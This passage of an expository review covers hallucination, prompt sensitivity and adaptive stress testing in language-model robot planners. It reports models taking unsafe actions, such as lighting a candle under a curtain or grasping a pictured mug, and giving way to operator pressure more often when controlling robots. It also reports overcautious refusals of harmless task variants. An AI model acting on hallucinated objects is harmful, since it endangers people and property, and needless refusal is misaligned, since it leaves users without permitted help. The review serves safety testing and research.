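| Light a candle under a curtain | 29 | 26 | 57 | 48 | 14 | 30 |
| Clear away a knife | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 34 | 35 |
| Pick up a mug that is only a picture | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 50 | 30 |

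The candle error looks like a vision problem, because the curtain hangs a few centimeters above the wick, a distance that is easy to state in words but hard to judge from a picture. Vision can't explain the knife error. Models almost never chose the toy box for the knife in a single answer, even with an image, but they chose it in more than half of the runs when they worked step by step from text alone. This may be because a model acting in steps picks up the knife before considering where to put it.

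Mistaking the mug for a real object comes closest to a hallucination in the strict sense. The mug is an image on a monitor, and a robot that tries to grasp it damages the screen. Half of the simulator runs ended that way. The 50 runs in the text version are less trustworthy because the sensor log could reasonably be read as describing a real mug.

*SayDo* also suggests that not all models get worse when they move from text to robots. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rose from 2% to 80%. The two GPT-6 models stayed at or below 10% in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 varied between 11% and 31% without a trend. Bhamidipaty and colleagues did find that Claude models got worse, but they used different situations and at least partly different versions of Claude. One study had eleven tasks and the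 other had six, so the choice of tasks could easily explain the disagreement.

Broader tests of skill can't separate seeing from planning as finely, and those that use a robot also count clumsy movements as failures. *Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed movement from the test by asking 28 vision-language models 699 questions about reasoning and planning in physical settings. The best model answered 75.0% correctly, so every model got at least a quarter of the questions wrong even with no robot to control. Accuracy doesn't show, however, how many of the wrong answers relied on something that wasn't there.

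### Weighing the explanations

Pressure to complete the task is the best-supported explanation for hallucination. Two of *HEAL*'s alterations test this almost directly. In both, the model typically reads about an object that the scene lacks, but the task needs that object in only one of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned 0.2% of the absent objects when they were irrelevant and 46% when they were needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking mentioned 0.2% and 51%. These models could evidently detect that an object was missing, and they disregarded its absence mainly when the task required the object.

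Small models don't fit this pattern. Gemma 2 9B mentioned 81% of the irrelevant objects and only 47% of the needed ones. It seems to have put whatever the instruction mentioned into its goals, a simpler fault that had largely disappeared from larger models by 2025.

Chakraborty and colleagues also blame co-occurrence, the tendency of a model to add objects that usually appear together in its training text. Their evidence is that when both the soap and the washing machine were missing from a laundry scene, models tended to invent the machine and leave out the soap. This is weak support, because soap goes with laundry about as reliably as a washing machine does, so co-occurrence should have led models to add both. Pressure to finish the task explains the difference better, since loading clothes requires a machine but not soap. The low hallucination rates on unaltered prompts are further evidence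 against co-occurrence as a main cause, since models that added typical objects would presumably do so in ordinary scenes too.

*HEAL*'s main results involved no images, so they cannot be explained by weak visual grounding, meaning a poor link between what the camera shows and what the model writes. Weak grounding probably causes additional errors in robots that rely on cameras. In *SayDo*, replacing the written description of a scene with an image raised the rate of unsafe actions by 11 percentage points. This was the only step between neighboring settings whose effect Alt could distinguish from chance.

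The last explanation is that models have not learned in training to decline impossible tasks. When the scene contradicted the task, Gemini 2.0 Flash invented 6% of the objects it mentioned, compared with 36% for its successor with thinking on. It was also the only one of the 12 models that refused in words, and 74% of its hallucination-free outputs on these prompts were refusals or empty plans. Its successor is newer but did worse, so a lack of general ability is unlikely to explain the hallucinations. How each model learned to respond to impossible requests seems a more plausible cause, although the study did not examine the models' training.

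By late 2026, "no trained habit" is too strong. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had learned to decline, since it avoided the dangerous action in 98% of *SayDo*'s chat runs, but it did so far less often when it controlled an arm. One of the two largest increases in its dangerous actions came when it first had to answer in robot commands instead of prose. A format made for actions may encourage a model to act, even though models in *SayDo* could still decline by speaking to the operator or making no further calls. Models also gave way to the operator's pressure about twice as often when controlling robots as in chat, which fits the idea that they are more strongly inclined to finish a task when they control robots.

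Declining also requires a rule for what to believe when sources disagree. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that studies hallucination in grid games, chess and computer terminals, calls this rule a conflict policy and makes it an explicit part of each test. *HEAL*'s policy is to always trust the object list over the instruction. That suits a simulator, whose list is complete. In a real kitchen, where perception can miss a cup behind the kettle, a robot that always trusted its own list would refuse many reasonable requests. The safest models in *SayDo* showed signs of this kind of overcaution, sometimes refusing or stopping to ask in harmless versions of the tasks, such as those with a wooden spoon in place of the knife.

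## What prompt sensitivity is, and how rewording changes a robot's behavior

A planner is prompt-sensitive if it behaves differently when the wording changes but the physical scene and the desired outcome don't. In *HEAL*, merely renaming objects in the scene description made some planners go wrong. Someone in the household can create the same mismatch between request and description by asking for soap when the robot's list says "detergent".

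Researchers have measured prompt sensitivity most thoroughly in vision-language-action models. In some of these models, a single word can determine whether the robot succeeds. There is less evidence on text planners. With both kinds of system, chance alone can make one wording look better than another.

### Measures over a set of phrasings

A single prompt can't reveal prompt sensitivity, because the fault lies in how behavior varies over a set of paraphrases. Let ℓ₁, …, ℓ_K be K paraphrases of one request in the same scene, and let s(ℓ) be the planner's success rate over repeated runs with phrasing ℓ. The basic measures are

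mean = (s(ℓ₁) + … + s(ℓ_K)) / K

worst case = min s(ℓₖ)

spread = max s(ℓₖ) − min s(ℓₖ)

Suppose two planners each receive five phrasings of a request, 20 times per phrasing, with these numbers of successes:

| Phrasing | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Throw away the sour milk | 18 | 20 |
| Put the sour milk in the bin | 17 | 19 |
| Bin the milk that has gone off | 16 | 18 |
| The sour milk needs to go in the bin | 15 | 15 |
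| Throw out the spoiled milk | 14 | 8 |

Both planners have a mean of 80%. Planner A has a worst case of 70% and a spread of 20 points, while planner B has a worst case of 40% and a spread of 60 points. Someone who always says "throw out the spoiled milk" would find planner B much less reliable than its mean suggests. *RoParQ* (2025), which tests language models on reworded questions, uses the standard deviation of accuracy across paraphrases instead of the spread, so one extreme phrasing affects the result less.

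The flip rate measures how often the chosen action changes with the wording:

F = P(a(ℓ) ≠ a(ℓ′))

Here a(ℓ) is the action the planner chooses for phrasing ℓ, and ℓ′ is a different paraphrase. A tester can compute the flip rate from written plans without moving a robot, but must first decide which differences between plans count as flips. For example, it may not matter whether the robot fetches the milk or the juice first.

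Some changes in behavior are correct. If the owner says "throw away the milk" instead of "throw away the sour milk", the robot should throw away the fresh carton too. A planner that acted the same way both times would be wrong, even though its flip rate would be zero. Ambiguous requests need separate treatment. "Throw away the carton" has no single right answer when there are three cartons on the counter, so a planner that picks a different one each time should have asked which one the owner meant. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) separates the two kinds of test. Each reworded request has one expected action, while each ambiguous request fits two possible steps equally well, and the only correct response is to do nothing and ask.

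### Separating wording from chance

Planner A's results are what one would expect if wording had no effect. With a true success rate of 80% and 20 runs, the measured rate has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 points. The best of five such rates exceeds the worst by about 2.3 standard deviations on average, or about 21 points. Planner B's spread of 60 points is evidence of sensitivity, since chance would produce a spread of 40 points or more in only about 2% of such experiments.

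The spread expected from chance alone falls to 13 points with 50 runs per phrasing and to 7 points with 200. It grows with the number of phrasings, reaching about 33 points for 20 phrasings with 20 runs each. Two published spreads are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used similar numbers of phrasings and of runs per phrasing.

Repeated runs make it possible to subtract the noise. If n is the number of runs per phrasing, then approximately

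variance due to wording = observed variance of s(ℓ) − average of s(ℓ)(1 − s(ℓ))/n

Planner A's five rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, slightly less than the 9 that noise alone would produce, so noise could account for all the variation. Planner B's rates have a standard deviation of 24 points, and correcting for noise leaves about 23. The flip rate needs a similar correction. If a planner opens the drawer first in 80% of runs, whatever the wording, two runs will differ 32% of the time. Testers should compare the flip rate between phrasings with the flip rate between repeated runs of the same phrasing.

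Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison partly by accident in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*. They were testing OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, on LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark, when a software error made them run the original instructions twice on the same 250 starting states. The model succeeded in 85.6% of episodes the first time and 83.6% the second. When they gave it a paraphrase for the whole episode, it succeeded in 47.6%. Rewording therefore lowered the success rate by 38 percentage points from the first run, compared with a 2-point difference between the identical runs. Both wordings were tested from the same starting states, so easier scenes could not favor one of them.

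Rounding errors add some noise even without random sampling. When the same researchers reran OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger version of OpenVLA that computes its action directly, 4% of 500 episodes ended differently.

### When one word decides the outcome

Watts and Cui (2026) report the most striking results in *Rephrase Before You Act*. They looked for pairs of phrasings that differ by a single edit but have clearly different success rates. π0.5, a well-known vision-language-action model, turned on a stove in all 50 runs with "switch on the stove" but in only one of 50 with "switch on the hot plate", a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

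The smaller gaps in the study need more caution because Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of phrasings for π0.5 at a threshold of p < 0.05, without correcting for the number of comparisons. They note that about 21 pairs would pass that test by chance. But on tasks that had been part of the model's fine-tuning, 44% of pairs showed a significant difference of at least 18 points. On other LIBERO tasks only 5% did, which is about what chance would produce. This suggests that fine-tuning tied success on the practiced tasks to particular words.

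Common sense doesn't reliably predict which words those are. In another comparison, π0.5 always succeeded with "fire up the stove" but only 6% of the time with "turn on the stove". Writing "pepsi" without a capital letter raised success on one task by 44 points. For the related model π0, describing an eggplant as "purple" raised success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

Watts and Cui then tried to fix the instructions without changing the model. They gave Claude a record of which phrasings had worked and had it write a short list of rules, such as never changing "plate" to "dish". A language model applied the rules once to each new instruction before the robot moved. Success rose from 93.6% to 97.8% on ten tasks from π0.5's fine-tuning, but the rules made no measurable difference on ten tasks from outside it.

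A few words seem to account for most of the gain. Of the 200 test phrasings, about nine called the stove a hot plate or a burner, and changing those words to "stove" improved results on those phrasings by 45 points. If all nine belonged to the ten fine-tuned tasks, which had 100 phrasings in total, that substitution would account for nearly all of the 4.2-point improvement. The method requires few resources and is worth using when a robot is known to have trouble with certain words. But it also puts another language model between the owner and the robot, which could change the owner's request.

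### How much models differ

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released robot policies, which all handled LIBERO's original instructions well but differed widely on paraphrases. Each policy ran 4,092 paraphrase episodes three times, with different random seeds. The paraphrases come from LIBERO-Para, which rewords the tasks in the LIBERO-Goal suite, so the table shows success on that suite for comparison.

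| Policy | Original wording (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Status of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.7 | 82.2 | Near-reproduction |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 97.9 | 75.7 | Awaiting verification |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 99.3 | 74.3 | Faithful to the protocol |
| π0.5 | 97.9 | 71.3 | Faithful to the protocol |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.9 | 70.5 | Awaiting verification |
| FastWAM | 96.5 | 51.2 | Faithful to the protocol |

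The last column shows how closely each test followed the official procedure. The top score comes from a near-reproduction, so the range of 51% to 82% mixes stronger and weaker evidence. The three policies with faithful tests still differ by up to 23 points. Across the three seeds, the standard deviation of a policy's average was at most about 1.5 points. Run-to-run noise therefore can't explain differences that large, though it could change the order of policies with scores as close as those of Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and GR00T-N1.7.

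These averages are a poor guide to performance on the worst phrasing, since each paraphrase ran only once per seed. The ranking also depends on who wrote the paraphrases, so a "language robustness" score is only meaningful together with the set of paraphrases that produced it. Cosmos Policy came fifth on LIBERO-Para but second of the six, with 89.1%, on LIBERO-Plus, another benchmark with its own reworded instructions.

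### Tracing the fault inside a policy

A policy might fail on a paraphrase because it misinterprets the words, or because it interprets them correctly but still produces the wrong movement. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) investigates these two possibilities in VLA-Adapter, a small model in which a language model's output feeds a separate action network. VLA-Adapter succeeds on 98% of LIBERO-Goal's original instructions and 47% of the paraphrases.

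The researchers first gave the model a paraphrase and compared the resulting action with its actions for all ten original instructions in the same scene. The closest match was the correct task 67.5% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so the model had evidently kept much of the meaning. They then ran each paraphrase alongside the original instruction and copied one internal feature from the original run into the paraphrase run, at the point where the language model's output enters the last block of the action network. This removed 96.8% of the difference between the two actions and raised the success rate from 60% to 96%.

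Yin and Zhang conclude that the correct meaning reaches the action network, which then mishandles it. The copying experiment alone doesn't establish this, because a feature taken from the original run would correct the movement even if the paraphrase had lost its meaning entirely. A smaller experiment without copying provides better evidence. Yin and Zhang estimated how rewording shifts the feature on eight tasks, then removed that shift on two other tasks. Success rose from 11 to 18 of 20 episodes. If the meaning had been missing, removing part of the feature could not have restored it.

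The diagnosis may not apply to other models. Copying the features of even the best layer removed only 10.5% of the difference in actions in SmolVLA and 31.3% in π0.5, so there was no single layer to repair.

The researchers added a text encoder to VLA-Adapter that processes the instruction without the image, and retrained the action network from scratch. Success on paraphrases rose from 47% to 71%, although the training data contained no paraphrases. With the same approach, π0.5 improved only from 73.6% to 75.6%.

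### Policies that ignore the instruction

A policy that ignores language has no prompt sensitivity, and Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) apparently found one in *Colosseum V2*. They trained two policies on 28 simulated tasks for one-armed and two-armed robots, then changed the instructions. Paraphrasing lowered the success of ACT, a comparatively small policy, by an average of 0.28% on one-armed tasks and 0.57% on two-armed tasks. ACT did almost as well with random words, an instruction for a different task or no instruction at all, so the researchers suspect that it ignores language.

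π0.5 looked much worse on the same test. Morgan and colleagues report average drops under paraphrase of 19.16% with one arm and 24.0% with two, but elsewhere they give 63.6% for two arms. The smaller figures appear to be percentage points, averaged over tasks in which the policy originally succeeded at least 10% of the time. The larger one is relative to success with the original instruction, across all tasks. Either way, π0.5 reacted most strongly to random words and least strongly to paraphrases, as a policy that uses language should.

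ACT also had the higher success rate with the original instructions, at 44.5% compared with 12.6% on the two-armed tasks. Ignoring the instruction evidently does little harm when the scene alone indicates the task. In a real kitchen, the same counter can be the starting point for many requests, and a policy that ignores instructions would have no basis for choosing among them.

A sensitivity test therefore needs a companion that changes the meaning. Li, Tan and colleagues keep the scene and the definition of success but give the policy another task's instruction. They then compute

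language share = (s_right − s_wrong) / s_right

where s_right and s_wrong are the success rates with the right and the wrong instruction. A share near zero means that the policy would have done the task whatever anyone said. OpenVLA-OFT has a share of 2% on a suite called LIBERO-Object, where it fetched the original target 96% of the time even when the instruction named another one. On LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks start from the same scene, its share is 100%. Across three policies and four suites, paraphrases did clear damage only where the share was high.

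The same check is useful after a repair. Li, Tan and colleagues trained OpenVLA further on paraphrased instructions, and the 38-point loss disappeared. An otherwise identical model trained further on the original instructions still lost 32 points. The repaired model's language share remained at 97%, which suggests that it had not eliminated the loss by learning to ignore language.

In Yin and Zhang's small test of VLA-Adapter on a real robot, the unmodified policy failed all 30 trials with the original wording and all 30 with paraphrases. The spread between wordings was zero because the policy made the same motion whatever the instruction.

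### How people word their requests

Almost all the paraphrases in these studies came from language models. Watts and Cui also collected 363 distinct phrasings from people aged 11 to 85, who watched a video of a task and asked for it as they would ask a child, an adult or a robot. π0 succeeded on 23.0% of these, compared with 24.5% of instructions that a model had deliberately made convoluted. Everyday speech was about as hard for π0 as wording designed to be difficult, even though its training had included rephrased instructions.

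Those people all described an outcome they had just seen. Dicke (2026) gave users more freedom in *Navigating Task Complexity*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. In workshops, 226 engineering students who were new to prompting robots typed requests for a robot to visit marked points on a grid while avoiding obstacles. A language model turned each request into a list of grid cells, and a program checked the plan for collisions and missed points.

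Some students stated only the goal and the rules, while others worked out the route and gave the model at least three coordinates. On the simplest task, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite succeeded with 38.1% of the detailed prompts and 13.6% of the goal-only prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, succeeded with 46.9% of the detailed prompts and 52.0% of the goal-only ones. On the hardest task, which added a fourth point, a fixed order and a ban on revisiting cells, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with detailed prompts, succeeding with roughly 35% of them and 15% of the goal-only ones.

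A route contains information that a goal does not, so these differences are not prompt sensitivity as defined above. They show how much a paraphrase test leaves out, because people vary in how much of the planning they do themselves, and which style works best depends on the model and the difficulty of the task. Before the harder tasks, instructors had advised the students to give spatial hints, so the later prompts do not show what the students would have written without that advice. Engineering students are also probably more comfortable with coordinates than most people who will own a robot.

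### Who decides that two phrasings mean the same

Simulator tests keep the definition of success fixed while the wording of an instruction changes, which assumes that every paraphrase describes the same task. Language models now usually write the paraphrases. Li, Tan and colleagues had one model write paraphrases and another reject those that changed the meaning. One of the researchers then reviewed 240 paraphrases that had passed and judged that 78 of them changed the task.

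If a third of the paraphrases asked for something else, the policy's different behavior could have been correct. But the average losses hardly changed when the researchers kept only the paraphrases the reviewer had accepted. The reviewer's verdict also did not correlate with how much a phrasing hurt OpenVLA, which was more sensitive to how far the wording was from the original. One person's judgment is limited evidence, especially since the reviewer knew the study's hypotheses.

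A single phrasing that asks for a different outcome can distort the worst case and the spread more than the mean. It can even set the worst case for the whole set, so someone should inspect the lowest-scoring phrasings by hand. Watts and Cui did this for π0.5 and dropped 8 of 23 sets with significant differences because the losing phrase could have referred to more than one object in the scene.

Automated judges were already unreliable at recognizing paraphrases in 2024. In *PARAPHRASUS* (2024), a paraphrase-detection benchmark, the best simple prompt had an average error of 20.9%, and changing a verb from active to passive sometimes caused errors. Newer models are probably better, but the 78 disputed paraphrases date from 2026.

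People may also disagree about what counts as a request. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes "is the book in the sidetable yet?" among the paraphrases of an instruction to put a book there. A parent might well mean the question that way, but a robot that answered "no" would also be reasonable. Failures on such hints measure how readily a planner infers an unspoken request, and studies should report them separately from failures on synonyms.

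Equivalence depends on the scene too. "Get the soda" and "get the Pepsi" are the same request only if there is no other soda on the table. A more direct test would show people the scene and only one phrasing, then ask which outcomes would satisfy the speaker. Two phrasings would be equivalent in that scene if people accepted the same outcomes for both. If people disagreed about a single phrasing, that phrasing would count as ambiguous.

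### From robot policies to text planners

Text planners are probably less sensitive to rewording. Each OpenVLA model in the tests by Li, Tan and colleagues had seen only ten instructions in its final training, one for each task. A general-purpose language model has learned from a very wide variety of wordings, and nobody has trained it to associate turning on a stove with one particular sentence.

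Kim and colleagues tested how rewording affects text planners. In their benchmark, a model reads descriptions of a household, explores it step by step and issues text commands. They reworded 226 goals in 29 ways, which produced 6,554 instructions. Every model's success rate fell, by 21% to 52% relative to the original wording. Mistral-Small-3-24B, a general model with no extra training for these tasks, had the smallest drop, from 80.7% to 63.8%. One specially trained model with 7 billion parameters fell from 95.8% to 61.8%, slightly below Mistral.

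Replacing object names with synonyms caused most of the drop in performance. The specially trained model succeeded in 89.2% of episodes when the instruction used the object's usual name, but only 12.1% when it used a synonym. Yet models of this size matched a synonym to the right object nearly 80% of the time when they could see the full list of names. The failures arose during exploration, when an agent looking for a "novel" might find a "book" and have to decide whether to take it or keep searching for something labeled "novel". Yin and Zhang found a similar gap between grasping meaning and acting on it in a very different kind of model, which makes it more likely that the problem is general.

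The models in this test had at most 24 billion parameters, so they are much weaker than the leading planners of late 2026. *MobiAgent* (2026) compares two planners built on a stronger model, GPT-5.4, using four household tasks with three equivalent phrasings each. For disposing of trash, one planner produced 6, 12 and 3 subtasks, while the other produced 12 each time. The second planner has to choose every subtask from a fixed catalogue of skills, which leaves less room for wording to change the plan. But each planner produced only one plan per phrasing, so some of the variation may be sampling noise, and a plan with fewer steps is not necessarily worse.

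A robot in which a reasoning model writes instructions for a vision-language-action model can inherit the second model's sensitivity to wording. If the owner says "stove", the planner could still pass on "hot plate", and the vision-language-action model could fail on that phrase. Testing only the text plan would miss this failure, because the plan is correct. Restricting the planner to phrasings that the vision-language-action model has already handled well would avoid it.

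Rewording can also mislead a program that checks an agent's actions. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, rewording requests had no measurable effect on the agent working alone, but it lowered performance when a program matched each request to a step and blocked steps that were out of order. The program mistook "the major equipment acquisition" for a neighboring step, so it could block an action that the agent had chosen correctly.

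## Searching for the wording and sensor conditions that break a planner

Most paraphrase tests change the instruction but give the planner a complete, accurate description of its surroundings. On the road, a car may lose its speed readings while its software lists the remaining details in an unusual order. Testers who choose such combinations by hand will try only a few.

Adaptive stress testing uses a search program to choose the disturbances in a simulation. The program learns which ones bring the system closer to failure. The method comes from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the method found several kinds of near mid-air collision in a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, and that the results contributed to the system's certification. Chakraborty and colleagues adapted the method to language-model planners in their study of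 distorted sensor readings, which mainly used a simulated highway.

### One frozen moment on the highway

The planner drives one car. Its prompt gives the position, speed, acceleration and lane of that car and of the five nearest others, along with a preferred driving style and three worked examples from similar scenes. The planner outputs one of five actions: change lanes left, change lanes right, idle (keep the current lane and speed), accelerate or decelerate.

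The test freezes the traffic at one moment and repeats five steps:

1. The search program picks an alteration, such as deleting all the speeds, and adds it to those already in place.
2. A prompt generator writes five prompts with these alterations. The five are identical unless the alterations include something random.
3. The planner makes one decision for each prompt.
4. A formula scores how bad the five decisions are.
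5. The search program receives the change in the score as its reward and stores the decisions for reuse.

If Uₖ is the score after k alterations, the rewards along a path add up to the final score:

U₁ + (U₂ − U₁) + … + (Uₖ − Uₖ₋₁) = Uₖ

An alteration that does nothing by itself can therefore still pay off if it leads to a bad combination.

The program chooses its next alteration by Monte-Carlo tree search, which treats successive alterations as the branches of a tree. In its usual form, the search follows the branch with the highest value of

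average reward + c · √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the fork, n is the number of times the search has taken that branch, and c is a constant. The second term is large for branches that the search has rarely tried, so it keeps exploring while spending most of its effort on promising combinations.

### Altered wording and altered information

The highway test allows nine alterations. Chakraborty and colleagues treat the first four in the table as changes of phrasing and the other five as changes of sensor information.

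| Alteration | What it changes | Should the decision stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the order of the details | Wording only | Yes |
| Remove the worked examples | Guidance | Usually |
| Ask for cautious driving | The request | Not always |
| Ask for fast driving when safe | The request | Not always |
| Remove positions | Information | Not always |
| Remove speeds | Information | Not always |
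| Remove accelerations | Information | Not always |
| Remove lanes | Information | Not always |
| Add small random errors to the readings | Information | Nearly always |

Only the shuffle is clearly a paraphrase, so only it clearly tests prompt sensitivity as the previous section uses the term. The cautious style tells the planner to "drive safely and avoid collisions", while the other style also asks it to drive fast when that is safe. A planner that always acted the same under both would be ignoring part of its instructions. Without speed readings, a careful driver would leave more room, so switching from "idle" to "decelerate" could be the best available decision. The examples also carry information, since one relies on a preferred following distance of 30 meters that the planner may not otherwise know.

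The random errors, by contrast, should rarely change what a driver does, because their standard deviation is 0.2, or about 20 centimeters for a position.

Chakraborty and colleagues accept that some inconsistency is natural but argue that engineers need to know about it so they can switch to a safer controller. That is a good reason to run the test, though not every changed decision is a fault. Their clearest evidence of prompt sensitivity comes from a preliminary test with alterations chosen by hand, in which shuffling the details drastically affected how often decisions changed, with or without sensor noise.

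Other test designs make it easier to identify what caused a failure. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language-action models, applies one disturbance at a time and keeps the task and random seed fixed, but it does not test combinations of disturbances. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) gave a scripted planner and a small language model the same faults in a simulated pick-and-place task. With late sensor data, a slipping grip or unreachable targets, both planners succeeded in the same 33 of 60 episodes, so the language model evidently did not cause the failures. However, the task was simple, and the late data misplaced the block by only 2.5 centimeters. The highway test could use a similar control by giving a conventional planner the same incomplete readings.

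*Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) searches over names alone, looking for renamed vocabulary that makes even strong planners fail. Renaming doesn't change a conventional symbolic solver's answer, so any loss of performance comes from the language model. But the worst names the search finds may be ones that no user would type.

### Scoring disagreement and scoring harm

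The main score for a set of decisions is normalized Shannon entropy, which measures how much they disagree. With five samples and five possible actions, it is

H = −(1 / ln 5) · Σₐ (Cₐ/5) · ln(Cₐ/5)

where Cₐ is the number of samples that chose action a, and actions that no sample chose contribute zero. If three samples say "idle" and two say "decelerate", then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) / ln 5 = 0.673 / 1.609 ≈ 0.42

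Five identical decisions score 0 and five different ones score 1. Chakraborty and colleagues also try a second measure of disagreement, action diversity, which rises faster and gives 0.73 for the same three-to-two split.

Five samples per setting give only a rough measure of how much a planner's decisions vary. Suppose a planner chose among three actions with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, regardless of any alteration. Its five decisions would still be unanimous in about 8% of settings and include all three actions in about 31%. A search for disagreement would wrongly attribute many of those three-action results to the alterations, and it would never correct these errors because it reuses stored decisions. Testers can guard against this with little extra computation by drawing fresh samples for the worst settings before trusting the results.

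Entropy also doesn't detect a planner that is consistently wrong. In one dangerous scene, Llama 3.2 3B chose to accelerate all five times when prompted to drive fast and given only noisy speeds, but chose to decelerate all five times when prompted to be cautious, with the details shuffled and the examples left out. Entropy is zero in both settings, although at least one of the decisions was probably wrong for that traffic.

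Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this blind spot in question answering. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is chance. An entropy detector had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for errors that the model repeated in all 15 extra samples. The second range was bound to be low, because that group contains only errors without disagreement. More worryingly, varying errors became rarer in larger models, but repeated errors did not. If planners behave the same way, entropy will catch a shrinking share of their faults as models improve.

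A third score uses the consequences of the decisions instead:

L = −(1/5) · Σᵢ R(s, aᵢ)

Here, s is the frozen scene, aᵢ is the i-th decision, and R is the reward the simulator gives for that action. The reward rises with speed and falls sharply after a collision. If all five decisions are to accelerate into the car ahead, the entropy is 0 but L is very high.

Computing L requires a simulator, or at least an estimate of the reward, and L is only as reliable as that reward. R covers a single step, so a decision that leads to a crash several seconds later can still score well. R also favors speed. When Chakraborty and colleagues ran Qwen 3 8B with the prompts that this score had rated best, the car earned high rewards at individual steps but crashed because it was going too fast.

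### What the search saves

The nine alterations produce 240 settings, which is the product of 2 driving styles, 15 ways to keep at least one of the four kinds of reading, and 8 combinations of the remaining three alterations. Testing every setting five times in 20 scenes requires 24,000 model outputs. Chakraborty and colleagues put the cost at $95 with Claude Sonnet 4, at September 2025 prices.

That is not much for a safety test, but each additional yes-or-no alteration doubles the cost. Ten more would bring it to about $97,000, and taking more than five samples per setting would raise it further.

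The partial searches in the study visited about 60 of the 240 settings, so they took roughly a quarter of the work of a full search. For searches that used entropy as their score, the table shows the percentage of visited settings in which the five decisions included at least three different actions. The shallow search applied at most five alterations and the deep search at most seven.

| Planner | Full search | Partial, deep | Partial, shallow |
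|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61 | 64 | 61 |
| Dolphin 3.0 8B | 53 | 54 | 51 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 24 | 18 | 27 |

The researchers conclude that a partial search characterizes a planner about as well as a full one. The percentages support this for estimating how unstable the planner is overall. But if the tree search were good at finding bad settings, a higher percentage of the settings it tested should have been bad than in the full search. Testing 60 random settings should give the same percentages as the full search, so these figures show no advantage for the tree search. The partial searches also found fewer cases in which an alteration moved the planner from one firm decision to another.

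Guided search has more to offer when failures are rare. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports that it consistently found more failures than random testing in systems that interpret what is happening inside a car. *FATE-VLA* (2026) applies the idea to vision-language-action models and ranks each candidate scene by

α · p_fail + (1 − α) · d

where p_fail is a learned estimate of the chance of failure, d measures how different the scene is from earlier ones, and α sets the balance. The second term keeps the search from rediscovering the same failure.

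### Traffic, crowds and a Moon landing

On the highway, the effect of an alteration depended on the traffic. When another car was merging close by, Qwen switched between moving left and slowing down, and in 33 settings it chose three or more different actions. Removing positions or speeds tended to increase the disagreement in this scene, while adding noise tended to reduce it. When Qwen's car was in the rightmost lane with another car ahead to its left, it chose to slow down however the search program altered the prompt.

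The crowd-navigation test put a robot among 20 simulated people crossing the same area. The robot can move at any speed and in any direction, so the score was the average distance between pairs of sampled velocities rather than a count of fixed actions. Many alterations led Qwen to steer the robot away from its goal or toward people, or to exceed its speed limit. Exceeding the limit is clearly a fault if the prompt states it, but heading toward a person may not be, because one alteration deletes people from the description.

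In the lunar-lander test, Qwen fired thrusters to land a spacecraft at a target point in random wind, and the search used the reward-based score. In the scene the researchers present, removing the craft's position consistently led to poor rewards. No planner could reliably steer to a point without knowing the craft's position, so this result is better evidence about which sensors the craft needs than about the language model. It could still help a developer decide which sensors to install.

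All three planners in the full highway searches were small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and only Qwen was used in the other two tests. Larger models can differ from one another too. In a text-based test in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.2 did much worse when a small or moderate part of a map was hidden, while Gemini 3 Pro held up fairly well. Results from one planner are a poor guide to another, so a developer who changes models has to repeat the search.

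### Predicting uncertainty on the road

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested whether stored search results can be used to predict planner uncertainty while the car is driving. For each new scene, a program finds the most similar of the 20 stored scenes and looks up the five settings in which the planner's decisions had varied least. If the stored decisions for those settings still vary too much, the program predicts that the planner will be uncertain in the new scene. This takes no extra calls to the planner, unlike methods that sample it repeatedly during operation.

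To check the predictions, the researchers sampled the planner at each moment under the same five settings and labeled the planner uncertain if it chose three or more different actions. With entropy as the search score, the AUC for Qwen was 0.85 using results from the full search and 0.69 and 0.73 using results from the partial ones. With action diversity as the score, the full search reached only 0.70, while one of the partial searches reached 0.87.

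Chance could explain much of this variation. The published percentages correspond to 45 moments for Qwen, 60 for Dolphin and 33 for Llama. With 45 moments, an AUC of 0.85 has a margin of error of about 0.11, and more if neighboring moments resemble each other. One of Llama's false-alarm rates was 100%, but the planner was steady at only three moments. The label also measures whether the planner's decisions disagree, not whether they are dangerous, so even a perfect predictor would miss a planner that was about to make the same bad decision five times.

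### From finding failures to estimating how often they happen

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three goals for such testing: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing was designed to find the most likely failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a search program that is penalized for each disturbance, with larger penalties for less likely ones. This steers the search toward crashes caused by ordinary conditions rather than rare ones.

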